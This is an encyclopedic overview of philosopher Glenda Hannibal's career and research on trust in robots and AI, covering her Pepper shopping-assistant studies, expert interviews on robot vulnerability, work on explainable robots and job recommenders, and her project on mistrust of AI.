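# Glenda Hannibal: career and research on trust in robots and AI

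## Education, posts and collaborators

Glenda Hannibal is a philosopher by training who studies trust between people and machines, at first robots and now AI systems more broadly. She holds a bachelor's and a master's degree in philosophy from Aarhus University in Denmark and a doctorate in computer science from TU Wien, the technical university in Vienna. She works as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Salzburg. Most of her publications are in human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people and robots deal with each other. Engineers in HRI build robots that can work or talk with people, while psychologists and other social scientists test how people respond to them. In her doctoral thesis, *The Trust-Vulnerability Relation*, Hannibal (2022) describes HRI as standing on two legs, science and engineering, and she has spent much of her career working to include philosophy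 as well.

### From philosophy to robots

Claudia Vitt interviewed Hannibal in 2019 for a series by TU Wien's informatics faculty, which published the interview as *#5QW* in August 2020. In it, Hannibal recalls reading popular science magazines as a child and doing badly enough in mathematics that she never considered a scientific career. She specialised in social sciences at school and then chose philosophy, because a teacher had shown her that it was another way to approach science and technology. She planned to go into philosophy of mind and from there into cognitive science. Then a professor suggested social robotics, the design of robots meant to engage with people socially, as the topic of an undergraduate group project, and Hannibal stayed with the field.

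Hannibal was interested in how people talk about robots with apparent agency, which seem to act from intentions whether or not they have any. She wanted to know whether we are justified in speaking of such a robot's beliefs or desires, or of trusting it, and whether the way people speak during an encounter with one differs from how they make sense of the encounter afterwards.

According to the CV at the end of her thesis, Hannibal completed her BA in 2012, with a minor in cognitive semiotics (the study of how minds make meaning), and her MA in 2015, specialising in epistemology, metaphysics and cognition. From 2012 to 2015 she volunteered in PENSOR, an Aarhus research group on the philosophy of social robotics, and in 2014 she did an internship at the Danish Technological Institute. Her first papers date from these years and are about NAO, a small humanoid robot. One, written with L. Bertel,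 is a case study of children using NAO for learning.

In 2015 Hannibal moved to the Institute of Sociology at the University of Vienna, where she worked until 2017 as a university assistant, a junior post that combines research and teaching. She taught a bachelor's course that used social robotics to diagnose the state of society, and in a 2016 conference talk, *Bringing the Notion of Everyday Life Back to the Center*, she proposed studying what roboticists mean by "everyday life". She learned sociology mainly in the interpretive tradition, which tries to understand how people see their own situation and relies more on interviews than on measurement. That training shows in the thesis, which uses interviews as well as questionnaire scores.

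### The Trust Robots Doctoral College

Hannibal joined TU Wien in 2018 as one of ten doctoral candidates in the Trust Robots Doctoral College, where students from very different disciplines worked on a single theme. Markus Vincze, a roboticist, and Sabine Köszegi, who took a more sociological perspective, led the programme together. TU Wien's *DK TrustRobots* lists the programme as running from September 2018 to August 2021, with the university as sponsor. Hannibal's post ran until 2022.

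The college started from the premise, as TU Wien describes it, that people must either fully control a technology or be able to count on the good intentions and security of autonomous systems they cannot control. The organisers therefore asked when trust in such a system is appropriate, when it would be wiser to withhold it, and which experiences would and should change it. Researchers can test which experiences would change trust, but experiments alone cannot settle which ones should, which is one reason to include a philosopher. The ten topics ranged from scene understanding, or how a robot interprets its sensor data, to architectural space as a dimension of trust. Christina Schmidbauer, another of the students, worked on how to divide assembly work between people and collaborative robots.

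Hannibal was the first philosopher to join the human-computer interaction group of the informatics faculty. The organisers encouraged her to draw on her earlier disciplines. She calls the resulting thesis a hybrid because it has more theory than is usual for a dissertation in human-robot interaction and more empirical work than is usual in philosophy. In it, she argues that trust presupposes vulnerability, or openness to harm, then presents three studies.

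Astrid Weiss, an HRI researcher, supervised the thesis and was its most frequent co-author. She and Hannibal published a research agenda on companion robots in 2018 and edited a special issue of the journal *Interaction Studies* in 2020. Weiss then co-wrote the papers on the thesis's two online studies and a more theoretical book chapter. Hannibal wrote the first full drafts of all three, except for some of the data analysis, and Weiss gave feedback throughout. Peter Purgathofer, the first co-supervisor, brought Hannibal to TU Wien and let her set her own direction. Vincze, the second, taught her how engineers approach a problem.

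Hannibal also collaborated with the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. Its HUMAINT project (Human Behaviour and Machine Intelligence) studies how machine intelligence may affect human behaviour, and has a core team that works with experts from fields such as cognitive science and economics. Hannibal was one of these experts in 2019–2020 and again in 2021–2022, and worked with Vicky Charisi, a researcher at the centre. The collaborators had planned a study in which people would meet Pepper, a humanoid service robot, in person. A HUMAINT colleague was already helping to program the robot when the COVID-19 pandemic forced them to use online surveys instead. The evidence therefore comes from people who dealt with a robot only on a screen.

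Charisi co-authored the first of these surveys. Hannibal says she wrote the first full draft of that paper except for the quantitative and qualitative data analysis, which she mainly revised.

Anna Dobrosovestnova, a colleague at TU Wien, was first author of three papers with Hannibal about robots at work. One, from 2020, is about the disappointment of teachers who use tutoring robots. Another from the same year is about what happens to people's identity at work when they have service robots as colleagues. The third, a 2021 article with T. Reinboth as third author, applies the sociology of emotional labour to service robots. Hannibal's contributions to the paper on teachers included first drafts of the passages that tie disappointment to trust and vulnerability, so she was already using her thesis's central idea outside the thesis. Dobrosovestnova later joined Hannibal and Weiss on the second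 online study.

The psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist James Young, both established HRI researchers, reviewed the thesis. Hannibal credits both with extensive comments that improved it. Neither is a philosopher by profession, although the thesis's argument is largely conceptual. The thesis is dated 7 October 2022 on its title page, although the file name of the copy in TU Wien's repository contains the year 2023.

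### Conferences and the case for theory

Computer scientists publish much of their research at conferences, and most of Hannibal's papers appeared in three conference series. Robophilosophy, which has its roots at Aarhus and takes place every two years, brings together philosophers, roboticists and social scientists to discuss what social robots can and should do. Several of her conceptual papers appeared there. The ACM/IEEE International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction (HRI, also the abbreviation for the field) is the field's main annual meeting. Her interviews with experts appeared there in 2021 as a "late-breaking report", a short format for early results. RO-MAN, an IEEE conference on communication between robots and people, published the two online studies in 2021 and 2022.

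By 2021 trust had become a popular subject at both HRI and RO-MAN, and Hannibal was uneasy about how researchers handled it. Most colleagues she met took a well-known definition of trust, derived a hypothesis and then took measurements. She thought they were actually measuring reliance, which means counting on a thing to perform as expected without ascribing motives to it. She presents this as an impression from reading and conversation, not the result of a systematic count of studies. She accepts such work as research, but objects when people cite the results as evidence that trust is essential if society is to accept robots.

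Hannibal responded by initiating the THEORIA workshop (short for "Theory-Grounded Human-Robot Interaction") and drafting its proposal. The half-day event was held online on 7 March 2022 and was attached to that year's HRI conference. Her co-organisers were Nicholas Rabb and Theresa Law of Tufts University and Patrícia Alves-Oliveira of the University of Washington. According to the call for participants, Rabb's *HRI 22 THEORIA Workshop* (2022), the aims were to discuss how HRI researchers create theories, improve them and judge their quality, and to bring together people who cared about these questions, who until then had no obvious place to meet. Suggested topics included deriving a theory from data and borrowing one from another discipline to fill a gap.

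In her opening talk, Hannibal compared the choice between starting from theory and starting from experiments to the dispute between Plato and Aristotle over how we come to know the world. In the discussion, several participants wanted more theory because a study whose central term is vague can produce a result that nobody knows how to repeat. They worried that HRI might have the same problem as psychology, where many well-known findings failed when other laboratories reran the experiments. Participants also said that researchers from theory-heavy disciplines can separate concepts that an experiment would otherwise treat as one. These people had signed up for a workshop on theory, so their agreement is weak evidence of what other HRI researchers think.

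Hannibal concedes that conceptual work is hard to turn into anything an engineer can build. She had expected to end the thesis with a design matrix for trustworthy robots but realised that her work would not produce one. Instead, she made a set of cards with Alves-Oliveira, who has experience in design. The front of each card defines one element of trust, and the back poses two questions about it. In August 2021, five engineers from the doctoral college tried the cards in two groups. They first worked without cards on the behaviour of a robot that has to guide a person in a hurry, then did a similar task with the cards. The participants gave useful comments on the cards, but the pilot could not show that the cards lead to better robots, because there were only five participants, all from a programme about trust, and everyone used the cards in the second task, after some practice.

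### Ulm and Salzburg

In 2022, Hannibal moved to the explainable AI research group at Ulm University in Germany. Explainable AI aims to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. She already knew Felix Lindner, who had held the junior professorship in the subject since October 2019, according to Ulm University's *Jun.-Prof. Dr. Felix Lindner*. The two had written about a joint workshop at Robophilosophy in 2018, and in 2022 they presented a paper at Robophilosophy on explanations in human-robot interaction. Lindner died in April 2023.

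Hannibal's CV lists two lecture courses at Ulm for the winter semester of 2022/23, one on explainable AI and one on AI ethics. In 2019, she had told Vitt that most philosophers today like to work on ethical issues in the design of computer technology, but that these were "of very little interest" to her. She added that being neither a logician nor an ethicist in an informatics faculty was sometimes hard, but left her free to explore the subject on her own terms. Despite her stated lack of interest, she was already doing some work on ethics, and she has taught and written about it since. She gave a guest lecture on ethics in HRI at TU Wien in the summer semester of 2019, and drafted the discussion of ethical considerations for the 2020 paper on teachers.

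Hannibal moved to Salzburg between late 2023 and early 2024. Her 2022 CV lists her Ulm post as ending in 2023, and *Towards a conceptualisation and critique of everyday life in HRI*, an article she published with Karolina Zawieska on 14 September 2023, still gives Ulm as her affiliation. Journals often print the affiliation an author had at submission, so the article does not show when she left Ulm. The Interactive Intelligent Systems Group at the University of Salzburg welcomed her as a postdoctoral researcher on 1 March 2024.

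Christine Bauer, professor of interactive intelligent systems, heads that group, which specialises in recommender systems, the software that selects which songs, news items or jobs to show a user. The group's profile page, *Glenda Hannibal*, says Hannibal's task there is to extend the work on trust in robots to the relation between trust and knowledge in recommender systems and explainable AI. Bauer was her co-author on an online experiment about explanations in job matching. In July 2024 Hannibal also presented her thesis's claim about trust and vulnerability at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, at a seminar on trust in "software robots", programs that carry out routine office tasks. Her short talk was titled "The Moral Dimension of Trust", according to the Interactive Intelligent Systems Group's *Glenda Hannibal was at Dagstuhl* (2024).

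Bauer's professorship and Hannibal's position are both part of EXDIGIT, a programme with a budget of about €12.7 million. The university is using it to build up its young Faculty of Digital and Analytical Sciences until March 2028. EXDIGIT now lists Hannibal as an independent researcher focusing on AI, separately from the research groups. According to the University of Salzburg, she has also been principal investigator of SUSAI, a project on suspicion of AI, since June 2026.

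## Three studies of vulnerability in people and robots

Hannibal's thesis includes three studies of vulnerability, which she regards as a precondition of trust. In two, she asked members of the public about a robot that let them down, and in the third she asked robotics experts how robots themselves can be harmed.

### From the laboratory to the screen

Hannibal had planned an in-person experiment with Pepper, with at least 30 people in each condition. Her team had run a technical pilot in Seville, but the pandemic stopped the experiment, which was due to start the week that countries across Europe locked down. The researchers first thought they could wait two weeks. When the situation did not improve, they rebuilt the experiment as an interactive online survey, a format Hannibal had never used. That summer she began planning another in-person experiment, with James Young's team at the University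 of Manitoba in Canada, but she could not travel there in time.

In the online version, participants looked at photographs of Pepper and clicked through a shopping trip by choosing from set replies. This gave them some part in the encounter, but several later complained that they could not depart from the script.

### A shopping assistant that lets people down

Hannibal, Weiss and Charisi published the first study in 2021. They chose clothes shopping because they wanted to know whether people feel vulnerable in ordinary situations with little at stake, and because the games used in most HRI experiments on trust introduce competition. They adopted trust researcher Guido Möllering's idea that people take trust for granted until something goes wrong, so they built a small breach of trust into each shopping trip. They did not measure trust beforehand, because asking about it might have made people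 doubt the robot.

In the privacy scenario, Pepper greets the customer, offers help and shows some clothes. When the customer picks an item, Pepper suggests changing the gender on the customer's account based on that choice. Whatever the customer answers, Pepper asks whether information about the decision can go into future training material. It then tries and fails to repair the damage. In the economy scenario, Pepper offers a promotion but leaves the discount out of the final price. In the transparency scenario, it asks for irrelevant information, supposedly to improve its recommendations.

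The survey software assigned each visitor to one scenario at random. The researchers recruited people through social media, mailing lists and personal contacts in May and June 2020, and collected 98 valid responses: 36 for economy, 30 for privacy and 32 for transparency. They discarded another 364 unfinished surveys, so the results exclude anyone who quit because the robot annoyed them.

After the shopping trip, participants filled in the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), a questionnaire by Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle, who later reviewed the thesis. They rated from 0 to 7 how well words such as "skilled" and "competent" described the robot. Sets of four words give scores for how reliable, capable, sincere and ethical the robot seems. The reliable and capable scores combine into "capacity trust", and the sincere and ethical scores into "moral trust". Participants can mark "does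 not fit" if they think a word makes no sense for a robot, which was treated as a missing answer. The researchers then asked whether the participant had felt vulnerable, and whether the robot had ever failed to act in the participant's interest.

Pepper's average scores were low, between 2.1 and 3.9. They were lowest in the economy scenario, where moral trust averaged 2.13, compared with 3.61 in the privacy scenario. Hannibal takes the low scores as a sign that the breaches reduced trust. But every group met a Pepper that made a mistake, so the scores may simply reflect what people think of a robot shop assistant.

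People who had not felt vulnerable rated Pepper 3.06 on average for being reliable and 3.42 for being ethical. The reported test statistics imply that people who had felt vulnerable rated it roughly one point lower on both. The difference in the ethical score was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The other scores were also lower among people who had felt vulnerable, but not significantly so. Age may account for part of the gap, because older participants were more likely to say they had felt vulnerable and also rated Pepper as less capable and less ethical. The researchers considered these correlations too weak to justify an analysis separating the effects of age and vulnerability.

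Whether people thought Pepper was on their side mattered more consistently. Those who thought it had not acted in their interest gave it significantly lower scores on every part of the MDMT. In the economy scenario, 28 of the 36 participants thought it had not, and one wrote that the robot was "obviously acting for the store, not me". The researchers concede that the question about this contained a negation that may have confused people.

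They also found that some participants struggled to connect the word "vulnerable" with what had happened. In their written answers, people described losing control, having too few choices or worrying about their data. One participant thought that feeling vulnerable might be less bad with a robot than with a friend, because the robot might not notice.

### The privacy scenario again

Hannibal, Dobrosovestnova and Weiss (2022), in *Tolerating Untrustworthy Robots*, repeated the privacy scenario with videos of Pepper instead of photographs. They collected 32 valid surveys between March and July 2021 and interviewed 11 of the participants about a week after the survey. They expected participants to name different vulnerabilities after having time to reflect, but found no such difference. Trust ratings for the videos also did not differ significantly from those for the photographs.

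The researchers also reworded the question about vulnerability, and now explained the term as feeling uncomfortable or having any negative emotions. This time 17 of 32 people said yes, compared with 8 of 30 in the first privacy scenario. The gap in trust ratings was also larger:

| MDMT score (0–7) | Felt vulnerable | Did not feel vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 2.58 (12 people) | 4.46 (12 people) |
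| Capable | 1.87 (13) | 3.54 (13) |
| Sincere | 2.36 (9) | 3.72 (8) |
| Ethical | 2.72 (8) | 5.21 (6) |
| Capacity trust | 2.34 (11) | 4.13 (11) |
| Moral trust | 2.27 (7) | 4.88 (5) |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for sincerity. They are less surprising than they look, because the new question asks about any unpleasant feeling, and people who have just been irritated by a robot probably won't rate it highly.

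The groups are also very small. Only 12 of the 32 participants had a moral trust score, because "does not fit" counted as a missing answer. In the first study, 61 of 98 had one. Many participants apparently did not think words like "sincere" or "ethical" apply to a robot. One interviewee said that for a machine the criterion was "not so much trust, but maybe reliability", which is the mere reliance that Hannibal wanted HRI research to go beyond.

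The researchers then looked at whether people would interact with Pepper again despite the risk of another breach. Of the 17 who had felt vulnerable, 7 would, as would 7 of the 23 who thought Pepper had acted against their interest. Hannibal describes this as only a slight correlation between feeling vulnerable and being willing to interact again, but reports no coefficient. She also does not report how many of the 15 people who had not felt vulnerable would return, so it is unclear whether feeling vulnerable made people less willing to return.

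The reasons people gave were mostly practical. Some would use the robot again if it helped them reach their own goals, or if they could expect it to improve quickly. Others were curious, or wanted to play with it and do their actual shopping themselves. Several interviewees said that little could go wrong when buying clothes, though one added that a medical situation might be different. Other parts of the interaction often bothered people more than the handling of data. A non-binary participant was sad to hear from Pepper that an item did not match their gender, and others disliked having to choose clothes they did not want.

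Hannibal and colleagues connect these answers to the "privacy paradox", the observation that people say they care about privacy but do little to protect it, or give up personal information for a small reward. The parallel is loose, because the paradox is a gap between what people say and what they do, and these participants only said what they would do in an imagined shop. In earlier HRI research, Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux found the paradox in a survey but not in a later study that described concrete situations to people.

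The paper concludes that people might tolerate an untrustworthy robot even when they feel vulnerable. "Tolerate" is the right word, since a person can use a machine out of curiosity without trusting it. In the thesis, Hannibal makes the stronger claim that people were motivated to trust the robot because it was useful or entertaining, but their answers do not establish this. She acknowledges that the study had no control group without a privacy breach, so it cannot show that the breach caused the low ratings or the feeling of vulnerability. She also lists the small sample and the lack of in-person meetings as limitations.

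### Testing a precondition

If vulnerability is a precondition of trust, then everyone who trusts is vulnerable, but vulnerable people need not trust, or trust more as they become more vulnerable. A correlation between vulnerability and trust therefore does not test the claim. A person who trusts without being vulnerable would count against it, and the second study seems to have found a few. Among participants with a moral trust score, the five who denied feeling vulnerable gave Pepper an average of 4.88, more than twice the average of those who had felt vulnerable.

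Hannibal could reply that these people were vulnerable without feeling it. She defines vulnerability as openness to harm, which a person may not notice. This also fits Möllering's view that we rarely think about trust until something goes wrong. But in that case the survey question measured discomfort rather than vulnerability. She could also reply that a high MDMT score is not yet trust. Someone can judge a robot reliable and ethical without depending on it for anything, and these participants were only pretending to shop. The studies would then have measured how trustworthy Pepper seemed, not whether people trusted it. If neither reply is right, some people trusted Pepper without being vulnerable, and the claim that vulnerability is a precondition of trust is false. The data are not enough to determine which reading is correct.

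Hannibal discusses why people who felt vulnerable trusted less. She writes that one might expect them to trust more, given what is known about trust between people. She argues that the relation between vulnerability and trust is "not bidirectional". People must be vulnerable for trust to be relevant, but they may deal with their vulnerability in ways other than trusting. That would explain the low ratings from people who felt vulnerable, but not the high ratings from people who did not.

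Hannibal calls the first study a proof of concept and leaves the direction and strength of the relation to later research. She also says the studies show that the conceptual link between trust and vulnerability is present in human-robot interaction, but they show only that people who feel uncomfortable with a robot tend to rate it lower. She proposes an in-person study in a clothes shop, with and without a privacy breach. That could show whether the breach causes both the discomfort and the low ratings. To test the precondition, researchers would also have to vary whether people have anything to lose.

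A larger body of evidence does not fill this gap. In *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues screened 5,309 records published between January 2011 and June 2020, before either of Hannibal's surveys appeared. They pooled 36 effects from 21 studies and found an average of g = 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.46). Hedges' g expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, so this is a fairly small improvement in trust. The average excludes four extreme results; including them raises it to 0.36.

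This number is the average effect on trust of whatever the original experimenters had changed about the robot or the situation, such as the robot's voice, gaze or reputation. It does not measure the effect of vulnerability on trust. McKenna and colleagues sorted the studies by the kind of vulnerability they thought the situation involved: depending on a robot of uncertain competence, giving it sensitive information, playing a game for money, or being close to a large, heavy robot. They describe vulnerability as something the person feels, but they assigned the categories themselves without using any measure of what participants felt, whereas Hannibal asked people.

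The effect was largest in studies where people had to depend on a robot of uncertain competence (0.49). It was about 0.26 both in studies involving sensitive information and in those using money games, and 0.13 in studies of large robots. McKenna and colleagues conclude that developers who want people to trust a robot should concentrate on how well it performs. But their test found no significant difference between the four categories (p = 0.53), and only three studies involved large robots. They placed every study in one of the categories, so they had no group without vulnerability for comparison, and the meta-analysis cannot test whether trust requires vulnerability.

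### How robots are vulnerable

For the third study, Hannibal interviewed eight robotics experts between December 2019 and June 2020, for about half an hour each. She asked people who build and test robots because, as far as anyone can tell, robots have no feelings to report. She did not define vulnerability, so that she could see whether the experts could make sense of the word when talking about robots. The results are in her 2021 conference report and in a book chapter, Hannibal and Weiss (2022), *Exploring the Situated Vulnerabilities of Robots for Interpersonal Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*.

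Some of them had difficulty with the idea of a vulnerable robot. Allan Wagner of Penn State University thought the term did not suit robots well because it suggests that they have a will or intentions. Birgit Graf of the Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute for manufacturing and automation, found vulnerability a very human attribute and preferred to speak of situations where a robot "could run into problems". On Graf's reading, a robot's vulnerability is just its potential to fail, which has little in common with the discomfort that Hannibal asked shoppers about.

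Hannibal sorted the answers into 13 categories under four themes. "Embodiment" covers the robot's body, from fragile sensors and worn tyres to poor protection against hackers. Marc Hanheide of the University of Lincoln recalled a museum robot that drove into a hole construction workers had made in the floor. Michael Zillich of Blue Danube Robotics pointed out that such weakness can be useful. His company makes a soft skin for robots, and if something punctures the skin, the robot stops moving. "Processing" covers understanding, learning and decisions. The museum robot had missed the hole partly because it could not interpret the signs that warn people about building work. Other experts worried that robots learn bad behaviour because they cannot judge what is worth learning.

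The theme "people" covers what humans do to robots, on purpose or not. Paul Robinette of the University of Massachusetts Lowell described a game of Capture the Flag on open water in which people deliberately got in a robot's way, knowing it would turn aside for their safety. Hanheide had seen workers try to sabotage robots so that the robots would not outperform them. The last theme, "setting", covers the robot's surroundings. Graf said that corridors in care homes and hospitals were sometimes too narrow for the robot. Hanheide mentioned a friend who had more or less unconsciously rearranged her home after finding out where her robot got stuck.

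Hannibal notes that most of these weaknesses were already familiar from research on robot failures and cybersecurity, but she was surprised by how much the experts talked about malicious people. "People" was the second most frequent theme, with 59 coded passages. She concludes that researchers should ask whether robots can trust people as well as whether people can trust robots. The interviews give a practical reason to design robots that can cope with abuse, but they do not show that a robot could trust anyone. Hannibal also holds that robots lack the inner life that gives vulnerability its meaning for humans.

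McKenna and colleagues later blurred the two meanings by citing the 2021 report as evidence that roboticists think their field understates the physical danger robots pose to people. Hannibal had asked about dangers to robots, although Hanheide did mention that a robot that learns the wrong thing could hurt someone.

Hannibal coded the interviews alone, and all eight experts came from or worked in Europe or North America. She says she had stopped finding new categories by the end, but would have liked another five to ten interviews to be more confident in the list. She also suggests an online survey in which people without robotics training rank the weaknesses, to see whether they worry about the same things as the experts.

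## Everyday robots, explanations and mistrust of AI

### Robots in daily life

Hannibal's interest in ordinary situations, such as the shopping trips in the trust studies, dates from her years in Vienna's sociology department. In her 2016 talk, she pointed out that the notion of everyday life motivates the whole field of social robotics, but that its critics preferred to write about agency, gender or empathy.

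Hannibal and Karolina Zawieska returned to the subject in 2023, in *Towards a conceptualisation and critique of everyday life in HRI*. They found that HRI researchers use "everyday" in four ways. It can refer to places such as homes, nursing homes and airports, to routine tasks such as cleaning and cooking, to people who are not robot experts, or to the practice of studying robots outside the laboratory. Some researchers call the non-experts "naïve users". Zawieska and Hannibal object that such people lack only technical knowledge, and may know more than roboticists about everyday activities. Most of this research treats everyday life only as a setting for studying something else, such as trust or acceptance. Zawieska and Hannibal knew of just one earlier attempt to make everyday life itself a research theme.

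Their main reason comes from sociology. People take their daily routines for granted and notice them mostly when something disrupts them, much as Möllering says of trust. A robot in the home could be such a disruption. Zawieska and Hannibal therefore want HRI researchers to use robots to examine and criticise the way people live now. For example, researchers often discuss social robots in connection with growing isolation. With this approach, they would also ask what in people's lives isolates them.

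Zawieska and Hannibal recommend studying communities as well as single users, and following people everywhere they spend time, including online. They accept that very few people live with social robots, which leaves little to observe, so they propose research that is partly an experiment with possible futures. They outline a research programme but report no study of their own. Hannibal's one-off online shopping studies would not meet the programme's standards.

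### Robots in the classroom and at work

In *Teachers’ Disappointment*, Dobrosovestnova and Hannibal (2020) discuss whether a robot tutor should ever express disappointment in a pupil. Designers usually make such robots friendly and empathetic. But when good teachers show disappointment, they can let a pupil know that they care how the pupil does and believe the pupil could do better, and encourage the pupil to try again.

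A teacher's disappointment can also make a pupil ashamed or anxious, so Dobrosovestnova and Hannibal set conditions for expressing it. The pupil must already trust the teacher and must read the disappointment as belief in his or her abilities. The teacher must make expectations clear in advance, avoid sarcasm and give useful feedback. The pupil must also see the task as relevant and manageable. These conditions come from research on human teachers, and Dobrosovestnova and Hannibal say that further studies need to validate them. Such studies would be ethically awkward because researchers would have to risk upsetting children.

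Robots do not care about children, which makes it hard for them to meet the first condition honestly. Dobrosovestnova and Hannibal accept that interpersonal trust, the kind people place in one another, requires mental states and moral reasoning that only people have. They suggest studying trust in robots purely as an attitude that people take, and add that children may form it through play and pretence. They answer the objection that tutoring robots deceive children with the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's argument that deception is a problem only for those who draw a sharp line between reality and appearance. This reply is weak here because, by their own account, disappointment motivates pupils because pupils take it as a sign of care. A pupil who learns that the robot does not care loses that reason to try harder. Dobrosovestnova and Hannibal do leave open that later studies may find robots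 that express disappointment undesirable.

*Service robots for affective labor* (Dobrosovestnova, Hannibal and Reinboth, 2021) is about people who work alongside robots. It uses the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's idea of emotional labour, the work of managing your feelings because your job demands it. A flight attendant who smiles while annoyed is "surface acting", while one whose real feelings match what the job requires is "deep acting". A conflict between what workers feel and what they have to show can lead to stress and burnout, though many also take pride in this part of their work.

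The authors claim that HRI researchers have neglected service employees, with most studies looking at how people perceive the robot and few at how it affects staff. A robot receptionist has a small, fixed set of emotional displays, and its limits may leave more emotional work for the people around it. Employees can also step out of their prescribed role, and if enough do, the rules about how staff should behave may change. Dobrosovestnova saw this flexibility on a nearly empty flight to Vienna in March 2020, when an attendant chatted cheerfully with a passenger after the safety demonstration. A scripted robot cannot depart from its role in this way, and may help keep the existing rules in place. The authors add that robots designed to look female can reinforce the idea that service work is women's work.

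Their main example is the Henn-na hotel in Japan, which used robots for much of its service. Its managers had hoped to free employees to look after guests, but the employees also had to maintain the robots and manage guests' interactions with them. The authors also cite a restaurant study in which staff did gain time with customers. They recommend that service workers help design the robots and be free to decide that their problem is not technical.

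Newer evidence is more favourable to robots. *Rethinking Emotional Labour in Hospitality* (2025), based on data from 410 hotel employees, links employees' interactions with robots to less surface acting and more deep acting. Dobrosovestnova and colleagues had hoped that robots could be compatible with voluntary deep acting, and this result supports that hope more than their worry. But it concerns how employees handle their feelings, not the complaint from Henn-na about extra chores.

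### Are robots alive?

Hannibal's 2025 paper *Categorizing Robots as Living or Non-living* begins with the puzzle that children and adults class robots as living things, although robots do not meet the usual criteria for life. She compares two views of what life is. Essentialists hold that all living things share some defining property. If that property were metabolism, for example, a robot would not be alive however it behaved. Anti-essentialists deny that there is such a property, so on their view the boundary between living and non-living things may rest on looser similarities or on people's purposes in drawing it.

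According to the abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, her analysis suggests that people do not fully commit to either view. This could explain why they struggle to classify a machine that moves and responds like an animal, but it does not establish how they ought to classify it. The paper's subtitle, *From Descriptive to Normative Assessments*, refers to the step from the first question to the second.

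### Explanations on request

Designers make robots appear to have agency because people find it easier to deal with a machine that behaves like a social partner. The demand for transparency conflicts with this aim, since honestly describing a robot's sensors and software reminds people that it is a machine. Hannibal and Lindner addressed this conflict in their 2022 Robophilosophy paper, *Towards a Questions-Centered Approach to Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*.

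Hannibal and Lindner propose that robots should explain themselves when people ask. If a care robot stopped in a corridor and had to be transparent at all times, it would report what its sensors had detected whether or not anyone wanted to know. Under their proposal, the robot can stay in its role until somebody asks why it stopped, and then it must explain. Social partners ask and answer questions anyway, so the explanation need not spoil the encounter.

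Hannibal and Lindner treat questions as acts of seeking information. This is useful in practice because a question shows what the person wants to know. "Why did you stop?" calls for a different answer from "What are you recording?" The paper ends with a preliminary taxonomy of questions, which sets out the kinds of explanation a robot can or should be able to provide.

A weakness of the approach is that people have to know there is something to ask about. A shopper who does not suspect that a robot is storing personal data has no reason to ask what happens to it. If Möllering is right, trusting people will ask the fewest questions, so explanations on request would help them less than people who are already suspicious. A robot probably has to volunteer information about some matters, such as the collection of personal data.

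Later research by others gives a better idea of what people would ask. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) collects 1,893 questions from 100 people. Those who described themselves as robotics novices were more likely to ask about simple facts, such as what the robot had done or the current state of its surroundings. A robot can answer such questions only if it keeps a record of what it did, so engineers need to know in advance which questions to expect. The collection can help them fill in a taxonomy like the one Hannibal and Lindner began, but it doesn't show what a robot should disclose, because people may not think to ask about what matters most to them.

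Hannibal has since worked on transparency in cars too. The University of Salzburg lists a 2025 paper, by her and four co-authors, on how much drivers expect and want to know about the data in a "digital twin", a virtual counterpart of their vehicle.

The questions-centered approach also leaves part of the original tension unresolved. A robot that is asked whether it is really sorry cannot both answer honestly and keep up the appearance of agency.

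Hannibal turned to emotions in *Examining the Role of Genuine Emotions for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2023 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Human-Agent Interaction. People treat signs of guilt or concern as evidence of good will, but a machine can produce these signs without having the emotions. If being trustworthy requires good will, such displays invite trust that the machine does not deserve. A system does not need emotions at all if being trustworthy requires only that it work reliably and treat people fairly. Which requirement applies depends on the kind of trust in question. Dobrosovestnova and Hannibal had already held that interpersonal trust requires mental states that robots lack, and on that view a convincing display of emotion is not enough for interpersonal trust.

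### Explaining a bad job match

Hannibal and Christine Bauer tested the connection between explanations and trust experimentally. They chose job recommender systems, where a poor match can harm a person's livelihood and a company's profits and productivity.

In *The challenge of understanding explanations for user trust in AI*, Hannibal and Bauer (2025) ran an online experiment with a mock-up of such a system, called JobMatcher. They built trust violations into a job match to give users some reason to doubt the system, then compared groups who received different explanations of the violations (a between-subjects design). They used quantitative and qualitative methods to examine whether the explanations affected participants' trust in the algorithm and their understanding of the match.

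The explanations had only a limited effect on either understanding or trust, which makes the result for trust hard to interpret. People who recommend explanations usually hope that they will improve understanding, and that better understanding will lead to more appropriate trust. Because the explanations did little to improve understanding, the experiment does not show that understanding is irrelevant to trust. People who had properly understood the match might have trusted JobMatcher more, or less.

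It is also unclear which change in trust would have counted as success. Users should trust a system less if an explanation reveals a serious fault, but they may reasonably trust it more if the explanation shows that an apparent fault was harmless. Users are better off when their trust matches how trustworthy the system is, though a company that wants people to use its software may prefer explanations that always raise trust.

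Hannibal and Bauer also found it a problem for trust measures that people may ascribe either high or low agency to AI. A question about an algorithm's sincerity can make sense to someone who thinks of it as an agent but may seem meaningless to someone who thinks of it as a tool. Two people could then give different answers even if they agree about how well the system works. Hannibal had met a similar difficulty in the shopping studies.

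The authors also call for more attention to the moral dimension of trust. A job applicant may understand exactly why an algorithm ranked her low and still think the reason is unfair. To earn her trust, the company would have to change how it selects people. A clearer explanation will not restore that trust and may even confirm her suspicion.

### Why people withhold trust

Hannibal's current project, Suspicious of Artificial Intelligence (SUSAI), runs from June 2026 to April 2028. According to the University of Salzburg's *Call for Student Project Assistants*, it uses the notion of mistrust to investigate why people are unwilling to trust AI. Hannibal and her assistants will review the literature and interview experts, aiming to develop a conceptual model of mistrust that applies to people's everyday dealings with AI.

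The University of Salzburg's *Join the SUSAI Project as a Student Assistant* (2026) contrasts this aim with most existing research, which focuses on how to build trust. A researcher who wants to build trust is likely to treat unwillingness as an obstacle to remove through design, but asking why people are unwilling can show that they have good reasons. A job applicant may mistrust an algorithm because she doesn't understand it, in which case an explanation could help. She may also mistrust it because it has made mistakes, in which case the system needs to work better, or because she thinks the employer is using it to avoid responsibility, in which case the problem lies with the employer.

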